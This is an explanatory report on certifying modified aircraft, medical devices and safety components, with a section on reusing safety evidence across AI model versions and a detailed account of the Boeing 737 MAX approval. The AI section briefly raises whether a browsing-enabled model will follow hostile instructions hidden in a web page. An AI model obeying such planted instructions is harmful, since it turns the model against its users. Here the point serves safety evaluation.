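# Certifying modified designs in aviation, medical devices and functional safety, and what carries over to AI model versions

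## Reusing safety evidence when a design changes

Makers of aircraft, medical devices and industrial control systems usually develop new products by modifying ones that a regulator or assessor has already accepted. They might lengthen an aircraft, fit a new engine or rewrite a device's software, then seek approval for the result. Engineers have tested the old product, officials have checked it against the rules in force at the time, and customers may have used it for years. Someone must then decide how much of that evidence still applies to the modified design. The previously approved design is the *baseline*. A modified design is a *derivative* when its approval relies partly on the baseline's evidence or approvals.

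Three sets of rules address in detail when safety evidence can be reused after a design changes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applies its changed product rule to modified aircraft, engines and propellers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many medical devices by comparing them with devices already on the market, under a procedure called 510(k). IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, lets an assessor accept a component based on its record in operation, an argument called "proven in use". Developers of AI models face the same question whenever they release a new version of a model they have already evaluated, but the rules that apply to them are much newer.

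### The inference and its premises

Repeating every test after every change would settle the matter, at great cost and often to no purpose: new reading lights do not weaken a wing. Regulators therefore let makers reason from the old product to the new one. Reduced to its premises, the reasoning is this:

1. The baseline met a stated standard of safety.
2. The maker has described the change completely.
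3. The effects of the change stay within a boundary that the maker can find.
4. People will use the derivative under the conditions that the old evidence covered.
5. Therefore only what lies within the boundary needs new evidence.

According to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013), a notice on the wording of its rule for changed products, the rule is meant to have applicants evaluate a proposed change and its effect on the product, without certifying the entire product again.

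An approval certificate does not guarantee the premise about the baseline, because it records a judgement that can be wrong. The FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), the agency's main guidance on the rule, gives fuel tanks as an example. In 1996 a tank on TWA Flight 800 exploded in the air and killed all 230 people on board, and in a 1998 report an advisory committee counted 16 fuel tank explosions with 539 deaths. In 2001 the FAA wrote explicit requirements for preventing ignition, because applicants had not always applied the existing requirements properly when showing compliance. A derivative that relied on the approval of one of those designs would have inherited the error.

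Regulators and manufacturers also disagree about which earlier design a modified one should be compared with. Each derivative can become the baseline for the next, and the FAA adopted its rule in 2000 because small approved changes had added up to large differences from the original product. A working group of national aviation authorities has since proposed judging the most extensive changes against a *reference type design*, a configuration whose maker showed compliance for the whole product. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024), from a committee made up mostly of industry members, generally opposes any reference point other than the baseline. Committee members argued that the authorities' proposal would discourage manufacturers from making changes big enough to trigger a complete investigation.

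Describing a modified design takes more than listing new parts, because nobody looks for the effects of a change the applicant leaves out. The FAA expects applicants to identify functional changes, such as a wider operating envelope, as well as physical ones, and to include changes for which they plan to use previously approved data.

The *affected area* of a change is every part or function whose earlier safety findings the change may have invalidated, whether or not that part or function was itself altered. Suppose a manufacturer adds a fuel tank and a new fuel conditioning unit to an aircraft. The original tanks are physically the same, but fuel now moves between tanks differently and the quantity gauges must account for it, so the FAA treats the old tanks as affected and may treat the whole fuel system as affected too. *Locality of change* is the assumption that the affected area has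 boundaries that can be found. An official can check the other premises by comparing a description with drawings, or a condition of use with an operating manual. Locality is harder to check because drawing the boundary means predicting everything the change will leave unaffected.

Conditions of use can change even when the machine changes little. In the FAA's guidance, the "assumptions used for certification" include the flight envelope, the aircraft's role or mission and, where necessary, pilot training. Moving an aeroplane from land to water operation invalidates such assumptions, even if it has a good record on runways.

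### What a derivative can inherit

Approving a product "on the strength of" its predecessor can mean any of three things. The new product may remain subject to the older rules, reuse earlier findings that the design complied with the rules, or rely on the predecessor's operating record. Each can occur without the others, and each has different weaknesses.

An aircraft's *type certificate*, the authority's approval of its design, comes with a *certification basis*, the list of rules, each at a stated date or amendment, that the design must meet. When the design changes, areas the change does not affect can stay under the older rules if the applicant justifies it. Even an affected area can sometimes stay under them. One worked example in the FAA's guidance concerns the size of sudden opening that a pressurised fuselage must withstand. The original aeroplane met the older rule with an opening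 of 1.1 square feet, and the newer rule would require 5.74. The modified aeroplane could withstand 3.65 square feet forward and 2.65 aft, which was better than the original but well short of the newer rule. The FAA accepted the older rule because full compliance with the newer one would have meant major changes to the floor beams.

An applicant who keeps an old rule must still show that the new design complies with it. The applicant may try to reuse earlier findings by arguing that the new design is close enough to the old one for the same models and methods to demonstrate compliance. The FAA calls this a similarity argument, and its limits are under discussion. In the FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026), the committee proposes that a product should need a new type certificate when "none or only a minimal amount" of its existing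 compliance data remains usable. The authorities' working group had instead emphasized the judgements officials must make afresh. In its view, once officials have to evaluate a finding again, it makes no difference that the applicant can reuse some of the old results.

Operating records are a different kind of evidence because they come from use and may reveal failures that no test anticipated. The FAA requires service data to be sufficient and relevant to the hazard. Applicants draw these data from accident and incident reports, repair and warranty records, and counts of flight hours.

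A single decision can involve all three. The guidance describes a derivative airliner with a fuel valve for its auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies power mainly on the ground. To reduce the risk of fire after repeated failed starts, a later rule required aircraft to show the crew whether such valves were open, closed or moving. The derivative did not do this. The applicant asked to keep the earlier version of the rule, arguing that the valve and its actuator were essentially unchanged, that the FAA had already found them compliant with that version, and that the fleet had operated them more than 100 million times with acceptable results. The applicant added that new electronics would detect a valve that failed to cycle properly and block further starts. The operating record supports the case for applying the earlier rule only because the valve in the new aircraft is, for practical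 purposes, the same as the one in the record.

### Three routes to approval

In aviation, the applicant proposes how to classify a change and which rules should govern it, and the FAA makes the final decision. More extensive changes must meet more of the current rules, and the most extensive require a new type certificate. The baseline for comparison must be one specific approved configuration, since a model name can cover many.

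For medical devices, the maker chooses a *predicate*, a legally marketed device to compare with the new one. The FDA then decides whether the two are *substantially equivalent*, meaning that the new device has the same intended use and is as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) contrasts this comparative standard with premarket approval, a stricter route in which the maker demonstrates safety and effectiveness independently. The agency relies in part on its earlier finding about the predicate, and asks for more evidence as safety-relevant differences grow. The submission may concern a modified product or a new one, so the predicate is not always an earlier version of the device under review.

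Under the "proven in use" route in IEC 61508, an assessor judges from data on a component's past operation whether it is fit for a safety function elsewhere. The textbook chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* sets out severe conditions for this. The software must be exactly the same version throughout, its future *operational profile* (the distribution of inputs and conditions it meets in use) must match the past one, and every failure must have been detected. Relaxing these conditions slightly can weaken the conclusion a lot, because software contains many points at which a small difference in input produces completely different behaviour. Proven-in-use evidence therefore transfers much more readily between installations than between versions.

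| Route | Item under review | Point of comparison | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA changed product rule | Modified design, with every area the change affects | Baseline in one approved configuration | FAA, on the applicant's proposal |
| FDA 510(k) | New or modified device | Legally marketed predicate | FDA |
| IEC 61508 proven in use | Component in its intended future use | The same component's operating record | Assessor |

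### Versions of an AI model

A *model version* is a released AI model, identified by its weights and by the instructions, tools and safeguards deployed with it. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model responds to an input. Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of data, usually by predicting the next fragment of text. In post-training, the developer trains it further on examples, ratings or tasks with checkable answers, so that it follows instructions, works through problems and declines certain requests.

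Besides the weights, a version consists of system instructions, tools and safeguards. System instructions are text that the developer or a business customer supplies ahead of the user's request. Tools let the model search the web, run programs or send messages. Safeguards include filters that block dangerous outputs and monitoring for misuse. A developer can change any of these without changing the others, and under this definition each change makes a new version, even if the product keeps its name.

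It makes sense to count an AI model's surroundings as part of its version because they affect how it behaves. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that prompts, retrieved documents, tool interfaces and users' working habits affect a model's behaviour so strongly that nobody can assess its safety separately from them. Signatories to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, similarly agree that risk assessment should cover the software around a model and the computing resources available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee them.

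Some of these changes are easy to describe. A new tool has a specification, and revised instructions can be read. New weights are harder to describe, because a developer may have a complete record of the training and still not know which behaviours it altered. Lee and colleagues write that developers discover a model's capabilities after training and do not define them beforehand. Businesses that build products on another company's model can be in a worse position, since the supplier may update the model without telling them, which leaves them with no description of the change to start from.

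Evidence about a model can also concern either its *capability* (what it is able to do) or its *propensity* (what it tends to do in given circumstances), and a change can affect one without the other. One test might measure whether a model can write working malicious software, and another how often it agrees to when asked. Post-training could make refusals much rarer without changing the skill, and then only the capability result would still hold.

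Developers have reason to reuse earlier results because careful evaluation takes specialist labour and delays a release, and companies often produce several closely related models together. Signatories to the European code need not duplicate earlier assessments that are "still appropriate" to a model's risks. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes another way to reduce the work, using Anthropic's model family as an example. If the company trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku at once, shows that Opus is safe and applies similar protections to the other two, most of the work is on Opus. This resembles the 510(k) more than the changed product rule, because it compares related models instead of successive versions of one model. It also gives the developer a financial interest in finding the models alike, much as an aircraft manufacturer gains from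 having a change classified as minor.

A *safety case* is the usual way to set out such reasoning. It is a documented, structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context of operation. Engineers developed the practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A typical case breaks a main claim into smaller ones, attaches evidence to each, and explains why the evidence supports the claim. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), several leading AI developers referred to safety cases in their risk frameworks by November 2025. Adoption at that time was limited and inconsistent, and experts still disputed whether the method suits general-purpose AI.

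Lee and colleagues argue that safety evidence for AI systems goes out of date because the systems keep changing through fine-tuning, retraining and wider access to tools, whereas aircraft software is frozen after certification. This contrast is slightly overstated. Aircraft software also changes, which is one reason for having a changed product rule, and an AI developer can freeze a released set of weights. But AI developers change their models more often and are less able to trace a change in training to its effects. Lee and colleagues propose keeping claims and evidence traceable across versions and regenerating them as the system evolves. They reviewed 112 earlier studies and worked through one case, a government system for evaluating tenders. That is a reasonable basis for proposing a structure, but they did not measure how much evidence an update invalidates.

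When a safety case for a derivative model reuses evidence from an earlier version, it needs a separate claim that the earlier result also holds for the new version. Suppose a developer gives an existing model a web browser and changes nothing else. An old test of the model's chemistry knowledge, run without tools, still applies to the weights, but it no longer shows what a user can get from the product, because the model can now look things up. If the tested version could not open web pages, no earlier result bears directly on whether the model will follow hostile instructions hidden in one.

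## How aviation decides which rules a modified aircraft must meet

Two sections of Title 14 of the US federal regulations determine how far an aircraft maker can rely on an earlier approval. Section 21.19 covers changes so extensive that the maker needs a new type certificate. Section 21.101 covers all other changes and determines which version of each safety rule the modified design must meet. The FAA keeps revising its standards and numbers each amendment. For example, an aeroplane approved "to Amendment 25-143" meets Part 25, the standards for airliners, as it stood after that amendment.

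By default, section 21.101 requires a change and every area it affects to meet the rules in force on the date of application. A maker can keep an older rule only through an exception. Before 2000, the default was almost the reverse.

### Why the FAA rewrote the rule in 2000

Before the early 1940s, a maker who wanted to fit a different engine had to apply for a new type certificate and meet the standards then in force. According to the FAA's final rule (Federal Register, 2000), this was not a great burden because the standards hardly changed between applications. Then technology and the standards began to change quickly, and a maker making an extensive change could face rules very different from those its aircraft had originally met. The FAA's predecessor responded by requiring a new certificate only when the change was quite extensive.

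For smaller changes, the old section 21.101 let an applicant meet either the rules listed in the existing certificate or the current ones. The FAA could require later rules if it showed that the old ones had no adequate standard for a new feature. The section did not allow it to require later rules simply to make a product safer.

Developing a wholly new aircraft had meanwhile become very expensive, so makers launched fewer of them and kept old designs in production through a series of amendments. Some aeroplanes being built in 2000 descended from models certified 25 years earlier. A maker could accumulate small changes this way without ever having to show that the newest model met all current standards. The FAA wrote that in practice these aeroplanes had features addressing the intent of most current standards, and it did not call them unsafe.

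A company that designed an aircraft from scratch had to meet newer standards than a competitor that modified an old one. International concern about the competitor's advantage also helped prompt a joint review, which regulators, manufacturers, airlines and pilots began in 1989. When the FAA proposed the new rule in 1997, Fairchild Aircraft replied that the real problem was unfair trade, and that the rule would add paperwork and cost without a matching gain in safety. The FAA answered that competition had been one of the triggers, but that it was justifying the rule on safety grounds.

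The 2000 rule moved the burden of proof to the applicant, who must now show that an exception applies. It became mandatory for airliners in December 2001 and for other products a year later, with a less strict version for the lightest aircraft. One commenter predicted that makers would stop improving existing designs because certification would cost too much. The FAA disagreed but accepted part of the reasoning. It wrote that forcing unaffected parts of an aircraft to meet later standards could be unreasonably costly, and could even reduce safety if the redesign ran into unforeseen problems. Much of the rule's complexity comes from trying to avoid those costs and risks without restoring applicants' earlier freedom of choice.

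### Sorting a change by its size

The procedure starts by separating minor changes from major ones. The current text of *Changes to Type Certificates*, in the government's online regulations (the eCFR), defines a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. Minor changes automatically count as not significant. The FAA's guidance lays out eight steps for major changes.

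First, the applicant names the baseline and describes the change, including any earlier changes of the same kind that were approved without applying newer rules. For example, if a manufacturer has already raised an aircraft's weight by 4 per cent and then 3 per cent under the existing rules, and now wants to raise it by another 5 per cent, the FAA will assess a total increase of about 12 per cent. On an airliner, this would count as a significant change because it exceeds the FAA's threshold of 10 per cent for increases in design weight.

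The second step is to check whether the aircraft needs a new type certificate. Section 21.19 requires one if the change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that it calls for "a substantially complete investigation of compliance" with the rules. The FAA calls such a change *substantial*. Examples are replacing four engines with two and moving from a high wing to a low one. The whole aircraft must then meet current rules, and the exceptions in section 21.101 do not apply.

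If a change falls short of that threshold and the maker is willing to meet all the latest rules for the change and the areas it affects, the maker doesn't need to classify it further. Otherwise, the maker sorts the changes into related groups. Adding a section of fuselage to carry more passengers makes the aeroplane heavier and may require more thrust, so the FAA judges those three changes together. Modernising the flight deck at the same time has a separate purpose, so the FAA judges it separately. Grouping can decide the outcome, so a maker could try to present one large project as several small ones. To prevent this, the FAA asks makers to declare at the outset any changes they plan to make in sequence.

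The fifth step is to decide whether each group is *significant*, meaning that it makes the product distinct from its baseline. Section 21.101(b)(1) makes the answer automatic in two situations:

- **The aircraft does not retain its general configuration or principles of construction.** Turning a passenger aeroplane into a freighter, with a cargo door and a redesigned floor, changes the general configuration. Replacing metal in the primary structure with composite material changes the principles of construction.
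- **The assumptions used for certification no longer hold.** An airliner's first automatic landing system falls under this test, because its designers did not plan for automatic landings and the system may alter the crew's workload.

The aviation authorities of the United States, the European Union, Canada and Brazil have jointly adopted lists of examples. These are some of the ones for airliners:

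| Aspect | Not significant | Significant | Substantial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | Alternative engine in the same position, with less than 10 per cent more thrust | More than 10 per cent more thrust | Different number or location of engines |
| Materials and construction | Primary structure machined as one piece instead of assembled | Primary structure changed from metal to composite | All-metal aeroplane changed to all-composite |
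| Layout | Slight change in length from reshaping the nose or tail | Longer or shorter passenger cabin | High wing changed to low wing |
| Operation | Extra power for hot days or high altitudes, within the same basic operating limits | First approval for flight in icing conditions | Subsonic aeroplane made supersonic |

Some of these boundaries are numerical, but others depend on context. A redesigned floor is not significant by itself but becomes significant as part of a cargo conversion. Touchscreens on the flight deck usually don't invalidate the certification assumptions, but voice-activated controls probably would.

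If a group is not significant, the maker can generally keep the baseline's rules for all of it, but in the last of the eight steps the FAA checks that those rules are adequate. Suppose a maker adds an electronic display of airspeed and altitude to an airliner whose certification basis has no requirements for protection against lightning or intense radio fields. This change is not significant, but the FAA will still apply its later rules on both hazards. When no rule exists for a novel feature, the FAA writes a *special condition*, an extra requirement for that design.

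### Keeping older rules after a significant change

For a significant change, the applicant must list the affected areas. In those areas, the applicant can still ask to keep an older version of a rule by arguing that the current version would not "contribute materially to the level of safety" or would be impractical to meet.

The FAA illustrates the safety argument with an airliner that gains winglets, the upturned wingtips that reduce drag. Installing them adds a few fasteners to the wing fuel tanks, where Amendment 25-102 requires structural protection against lightning. The fasteners have sealed caps, which exceed the earlier requirement but do not meet the newer one. If the maker can show that full compliance would not materially improve safety, the FAA can accept the earlier requirement, and the sealed caps become part of the approved design. Similar reasoning can cover new seats and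 luggage bins in a lengthened cabin if they are identical to the existing ones.

The rationale in the Federal Register is that it makes little sense to force changes on a well-understood design with an acceptable service record just to meet a new standard. The FAA does not apply this reasoning when it wrote the new standard to correct a deficiency in that same design, or when the service record has no bearing on the new standard. The first exclusion stops a manufacturer from citing years of uneventful service as a reason to keep a flaw the FAA has since identified.

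An applicant who claims that meeting the current rule is impractical accepts that it would make the aircraft safer, but argues that the cost is out of proportion to the gain. The exception for fuselage openings, described earlier, was one such case. The FAA counts the cost of redesigning the aircraft and demonstrating compliance, but does not accept the cost of revising drawings or the applicant's limited finances as reasons. The agency admits that clear criteria are hard to specify, and reports that these requests are easier to justify when it and the applicant agree early that the effort would outweigh a small benefit.

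Such agreements are made in private. In 2024 Congress directed the FAA to propose a rule letting the public comment on exceptions based on impracticality before the agency approves them. In its July 2026 addendum for the FAA, the industry-led committee reviewing the changed product rule suggests posting the proposed exceptions on an agency website, but letting the FAA skip this step when comments are unlikely to provide new information. The committee would not extend the procedure to exceptions based on the lack of a material safety benefit, because Congress did not ask for that. A manufacturer that could use either argument and wanted to avoid public comment would then have a reason to choose the safety argument. The international authorities have proposed merging the two exceptions, which might remove that incentive, but industry representatives want the safety argument to remain a separate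 option.

The FAA sometimes grants an exception only if the design exceeds the older rule in a specified way. The committee calls these terms *additional design requirements and conditions*. Each set applies to one design and requires a level of safety between that of the baseline's rules and that of the latest ones. If a later modification or repair lowers that level, the exception is no longer valid. The FAA has granted exceptions on such terms for years without formally defining them. An international panel that reviewed the Boeing 737 MAX's flight controls asked the agency to define them, and the committee now recommends writing them into section 21.101(b)(3). It acknowledges the authorities' concern that using such conditions could make exceptions inconsistent.

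### A re-engined airliner

The FAA committee's addendum uses an invented case to show how a modified airliner ends up having to meet rules from several different dates. A manufacturer fits an existing model, the M2, with a new, more fuel-efficient type of engine and names the result the M2A. The engine is heavier and has a larger fan, and it changes the aeroplane's flight characteristics, the loads on its structure, and how that structure bends and vibrates in flight. The manufacturer must also design a new pylon to attach the engine to the wing, and adapt some existing systems.

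The number and location of the engines appear unchanged, so the manufacturer does not need a new type certificate on that ground. The change is still significant, because under the FAA's guidance a larger engine casing affects performance and handling enough to make it so, unless the increase is small. Current rules therefore apply to the new engine installation and everything it affects.

The manufacturer applies in September 2016. Amendment 25-143 has taken effect the month before, and it becomes the general standard for the M2A, which the FAA approves in August 2023. Three sections on fire protection are exceptions:

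- Section 25.851, on fire extinguishers, stays at Amendment 25-74.
- Section 25.855, on cargo and baggage compartments, stays at Amendment 25-123.
- Section 25.857, on the classification of cargo compartments, stays at Amendment 25-93.

The FAA had updated all three sections in Amendment 25-142, and the newer versions were in force when the manufacturer applied, but the M2A does not have to meet them because the new engines did not change or affect the areas concerned. The M2A can therefore have a newly approved engine installation and cargo compartments that meet much older rules, a difference that is recorded only in the list of exceptions. In the committee's account, the manufacturer later makes two changes that bring those areas up to Amendment 25-143. The whole aeroplane then meets one amendment and can serve as a reference type design for judging later changes.

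The committee does not mention that the manufacturer would have needed a new application date. Under section 21.101(e) of the eCFR, an application to change an airliner's certificate lasts five years, and this one takes nearly seven. For approval in August 2023, the new date could be no earlier than August 2018, and the manufacturer would have had to meet any amendments in force by the new date or obtain further exceptions.

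Another of the FAA committee's cases applies the time limit and shows how a two-year delay can change the rules for part of an aircraft whose design has stayed the same. A manufacturer applies in February 2023, when Amendment 25-148 is the latest. The planned approval then slips from December 2027 to December 2029, which moves the application date to February 2025 and the standard to Amendment 25-152. The new engine controls must meet that amendment's revised section 25.1309, the general rule on the safety of aircraft systems. The manufacturer obtains an exception for local adaptations to existing systems, on the ground that the revision would not materially improve safety.

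### The dispute over certification assumptions

An official can more easily see that an aircraft has a longer fuselage or a composite wing than judge whether its certification assumptions still hold. The FAA's guidance defines these assumptions as the "evaluations and decisions" that led to approval of the baseline aircraft's characteristics, which include methods of compliance, maintenance and crashworthiness. A large change could easily invalidate at least one of these assumptions.

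The industry committee considers this definition difficult to apply consistently beyond the published examples. The committee believes people see the definition as a "wild card" for classifying changes as significant, although the FAA addendum contains no case in which an authority used it that way. In 2024 the committee proposed that assumptions should count as invalid if the change introduces new types of hazard for the aircraft as a whole, or if it alters the aircraft so much that the maker can no longer reuse or extrapolate the original approach to showing compliance.

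The working group of international authorities rejected that wording in August 2025 as ambiguous and potentially too restrictive. It objected in particular to letting makers avoid a significant classification by reusing and extrapolating existing data. The committee replied that the authorities had misunderstood and that it had meant extrapolating the methods for showing compliance, such as tests and analyses, not the resulting data. The committee then dropped the word "extrapolated".

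Its July 2026 proposal defines the assumptions as the conditions, configurations and uses under which the maker demonstrated compliance. They no longer hold when a change to the aircraft's main characteristics introduces or modifies hazards "to the extent that the original compliance approach cannot be reused". Examples include replacing mechanical flight controls with electronic ones and reducing the minimum crew. The new wording is clearer than the 2024 version but narrower in one respect. A new type of hazard would previously have been enough, but now it must also prevent the original compliance approach from being reused. A change that created a serious new hazard could therefore remain "not significant" if engineers could assess the hazard with familiar tests.

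The authorities had already warned, when commenting on a related definition, that the committee's approach could add subjectivity and lead to fewer changes being found significant. Manufacturers would benefit from that result, but they can also reasonably complain about unpredictability, because they must plan a project years before they know how officials will classify it.

The authorities and the committee also disagree about what should happen when the FAA tightens a standard after approving the baseline. The authorities think a tighter standard can itself invalidate the original assumptions if the new design changes the area it covers, for example when a maker changes a wing after the FAA has strengthened its rules on fuel tank safety. The committee wants officials to compare only the two designs. It argues that no past change became significant because of a later rule alone, and that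 different authorities would disagree about which new rules were important enough. Existing texts support both sides. Under section 21.101(b)(1), the FAA must consider changes in the context of "all related revisions to the applicable regulations", while the FAA's guidance forbids classifying a change as significant because a later amendment is important.

A finding of significance applies to the whole group of changes, so if one tightened rule could make a change significant, the maker would have to meet the latest version of every rule for the affected areas, unless it obtained exceptions. The committee would instead amend section 21.101(b) so that a maker could not use an older rule the FAA finds inadequate. The FAA could then require the new fuel tank standard without also requiring the latest version of the other rules. The guidance already calls for checking whether an older rule is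 adequate, but it is not binding. The FAA removed the explicit requirement for this check from the regulation in 2000 because it expected later rules to apply by default.

These remain proposals, and on 17 August the text of section 21.101 in the eCFR contained none of the committee's amendments. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Extension Charter* (2026) gives the committee a purely advisory role and ended its term on 15 July 2026, a week after the date of the addendum. The FAA (2026) published a proposal in June to modernise certification standards for airliners and their engines, but its summary does not mention how to choose between old and new versions of those standards.

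The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a parallel rule, and its guidance on the rule has matching appendices for classifying changes and finding affected areas. EASA does not appear to have proposed a revision either. In May 2026, the four latest entries in its *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* concerned aerodromes, continuing airworthiness, approvals for aircraft equipment, and ground equipment for air traffic management.

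## What the Boeing 737 MAX inherited from earlier 737s

The Boeing 737 MAX went through this procedure between 2012 and 2017. The FAA approved it as a derivative of an earlier 737. By March 2019, two MAX aircraft had crashed, killing all 346 people on board. In both accidents, flight-control software new to the 737 pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

Two investigations examined the approval closely. Specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities wrote the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), which the FAA commissioned. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after an 18-month inquiry. The international team had more engineering expertise, but it examined only the flight controls and spent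 two weeks on Boeing's compliance documents. The House staff had an estimated 600,000 pages of records, held two dozen formal interviews, and were much readier to assign blame.

### Fifty years of rules on one certificate

The MAX's baseline was the 737 Next Generation (NG), a descendant of the 737-100, which the FAA certified in 1967. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure counted the MAX as the 12th derivative of that first model. Boeing applied for approval on 30 June 2012, and the FAA amended the existing type certificate on 8 March 2017, a few months before the five-year limit on such applications ran out. The main changes were more efficient engines, a structure adapted to carry them, new winglets, a reshaped rear body, electronically controlled spoilers (panels that reduce the wing's lift) and new flight-control software.

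The 737 MAX's certification basis combined rules spanning half a century. Its requirements dated from 1967 up to the time of Boeing's application, and Boeing chose to meet a few that took effect later. The FAA added special conditions, exemptions and the additional design requirements that its advisory committee now wants to define. The certification basis listed exceptions to about 40 regulations.

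The MAX's type certificate data sheet, the public record of its certification, did not accurately show which requirements the aircraft met. Section 25.1302 requires flight-deck equipment that a trained crew can use safely, both individually and in combination. The data sheet listed no exception to this section, which implied that the whole aircraft complied. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had applied the section only in part. A manufacturer or modifier who later used the MAX as a baseline could therefore have relied on a finding of full compliance that no one had made.

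The MAX also inherited the 737's federated architecture, in which functions such as the autopilot and flight management each have their own computer, only loosely connected to the others. According to the international team, this architecture had remained largely unchanged since the 1960s and determined many later design decisions. Boeing adopted some newer safety concepts for the MAX, but others were judged impractical.

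### The crew-alerting exception

One requirement that Boeing did not have to meet in full was the current version of section 25.1322, which governs how an aircraft warns its crew. Most modern airliners have a central system that collects warnings from the whole aircraft and displays them as messages in order of urgency. The 737 kept an older arrangement of separate lights and sounds. Boeing obtained an exception by arguing that full compliance would be impractical. The aircraft's architecture helps explain why, because a central system needs information from computers that Boeing had designed to work largely independently.

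The result was a compromise, worked out paragraph by paragraph. The MAX met five provisions of the latest version, Amendment 25-131. Additional design requirements covered two more, one of them technically equivalent to a paragraph in the older Amendment 25-38, which had applied to the NG. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reported that determining this took considerable research and background knowledge, because the data sheet did not clearly state which version the aircraft complied with.

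The exception covered only part of the alerting rule, section 25.1322, but the international team concluded that it also kept the aircraft from fully meeting section 25.1302, the rule on crew equipment. The two rules depend on each other, because a crew's ability to use its equipment safely depends partly on how that equipment warns them. An official who considers exceptions one regulation at a time can easily overlook a connection like this.

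It is uncertain whether a modern alerting system would have saved either aircraft, but the team's chairman, Christopher Hart, asked how well certification accounts for a crew that faces several alarms at once and may be startled. His question is especially relevant to an aircraft that does not gather its warnings in one place.

### How MCAS changed during development

The new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), ran in the flight control computer and was meant to correct a change in the aeroplane's handling that came with the larger engines. At a high angle of attack, meaning a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air, the nose tended to pitch up. MCAS then moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down without any command from the pilots.

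Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed windup turns, in which a pilot steadily tightens a turn and the load on the wings increases. Boeing later modified it to counter the plane's tendency to pitch up at low speed as well. The stabilizer has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, because slower air exerts less force on the tail. In his covering letter, Hart described this as a change from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

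The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the functional hazard assessment and system safety assessment were not consistently updated as MCAS changed, so an analysis of the first version could remain on file as evidence for a later version that behaved differently. A functional hazard assessment identifies the ways a function can fail and grades the consequences of each failure, and engineers use those grades to decide how rigorously to design and check the system. A system safety assessment then examines whether the actual design is safe enough. Boeing and the FAA also failed to review the design assumptions adequately or to identify the possible effects on the crew's workload.

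The international team found that the design of MCAS also reused "data, architecture, and assumptions" from a previous aircraft configuration. Nobody had examined in enough detail, at the level of the whole aircraft, whether the reuse was appropriate. The design had no extra safety margins or features to cope with conditions and errors that the analyses had missed.

The angle-of-attack sensors came from the NG unchanged. The aircraft had one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used the reading of only one at a time. A single faulty sensor could therefore activate MCAS as if the nose were dangerously high, and each further activation could move the stabilizer further. On the NG, a false reading could produce misleading warnings, but the aircraft had no MCAS to push the nose down in response.

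Pilots had little chance to discover this before an emergency. Boeing and the FAA did not select MCAS for extra scrutiny of how people would interact with it, so nobody designed tests of that interaction. Information about MCAS was also removed from the draft crew manual during certification. As a result, the FAA board that decides how much training pilots need was not fully aware of the function and could not properly assess it.

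Such omissions were easier because the FAA's guidance was looser than its regulation. The regulation required operating procedures to appear in the FAA-approved flight manual, but the guidance let Boeing put most of them in a separate crew manual, which the company could change without the FAA's approval.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive that added instructions to the flight manual for dealing with a stabilizer that moves when it should not. These instructions again depended on pilots recognising the problem and responding correctly. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. The FAA grounded the MAX in the United States three days later.

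### Following the rule and missing the interaction

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule. FAA staff had no doubt that the MAX qualified as a derivative. The team judged the process effective for discrete changes but said it had not adequately addressed cumulative effects, systems integration or human factors (how people use and respond to the aircraft).

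This finding concerns how Boeing and the FAA chose the requirements, and leaves open whether the finished design met them. The team also questioned how Boeing had applied three other sections, on automatic flight guidance, the flight manual and stall demonstrations. It reported that the documents on MCAS were so extensive and fragmented that it was hard to tell whether Boeing had fully demonstrated compliance. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure noted that both Boeing and the FAA had suggested that the certification complied with the regulations, and argued that two fatal crashes of a compliant aeroplane proved the regulatory system "fundamentally flawed". But if the aeroplane did not fully comply, part of the fault lies in how officials and engineers applied the regulations.

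The process did not lead to a deeper investigation partly because the FAA's guidance on which changes need a new type certificate concentrates on large structural alterations. It gives less weight to software that can move an airliner's stabilizer than to mounting the wing in a different place. The international team criticised the guidance for not treating changes in software, or in the jobs of pilots and maintenance crews, as possible grounds for a new certificate.

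Under the rule, the applicant was meant to start with the whole aircraft and could then show which parts a change had not affected. Boeing instead presented each change and its affected areas separately, and showed compliance one regulation at a time. Engineers carried out several risk and failure analyses, mostly on individual changes or subsystems. Boeing never evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the documents it submitted to the FAA.

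The angle-of-attack sensor shows why this was dangerous. The international team treated the sensor as unaffected by the changes because MCAS did nothing to it, but the sensor could still affect MCAS. The team therefore recommended that applicants examine "areas affecting a change" as well as the areas a change affects.

A broader reading of the existing rule might have led to the same examination. Like the old fuel tanks that the FAA's guidance counts as affected, the sensor was physically unchanged, but once MCAS relied on it, any earlier conclusion about how serious its failure would be was no longer valid. The team noted that the FAA had not clearly defined "affect", so engineers could reasonably have disagreed about what counted as affected.

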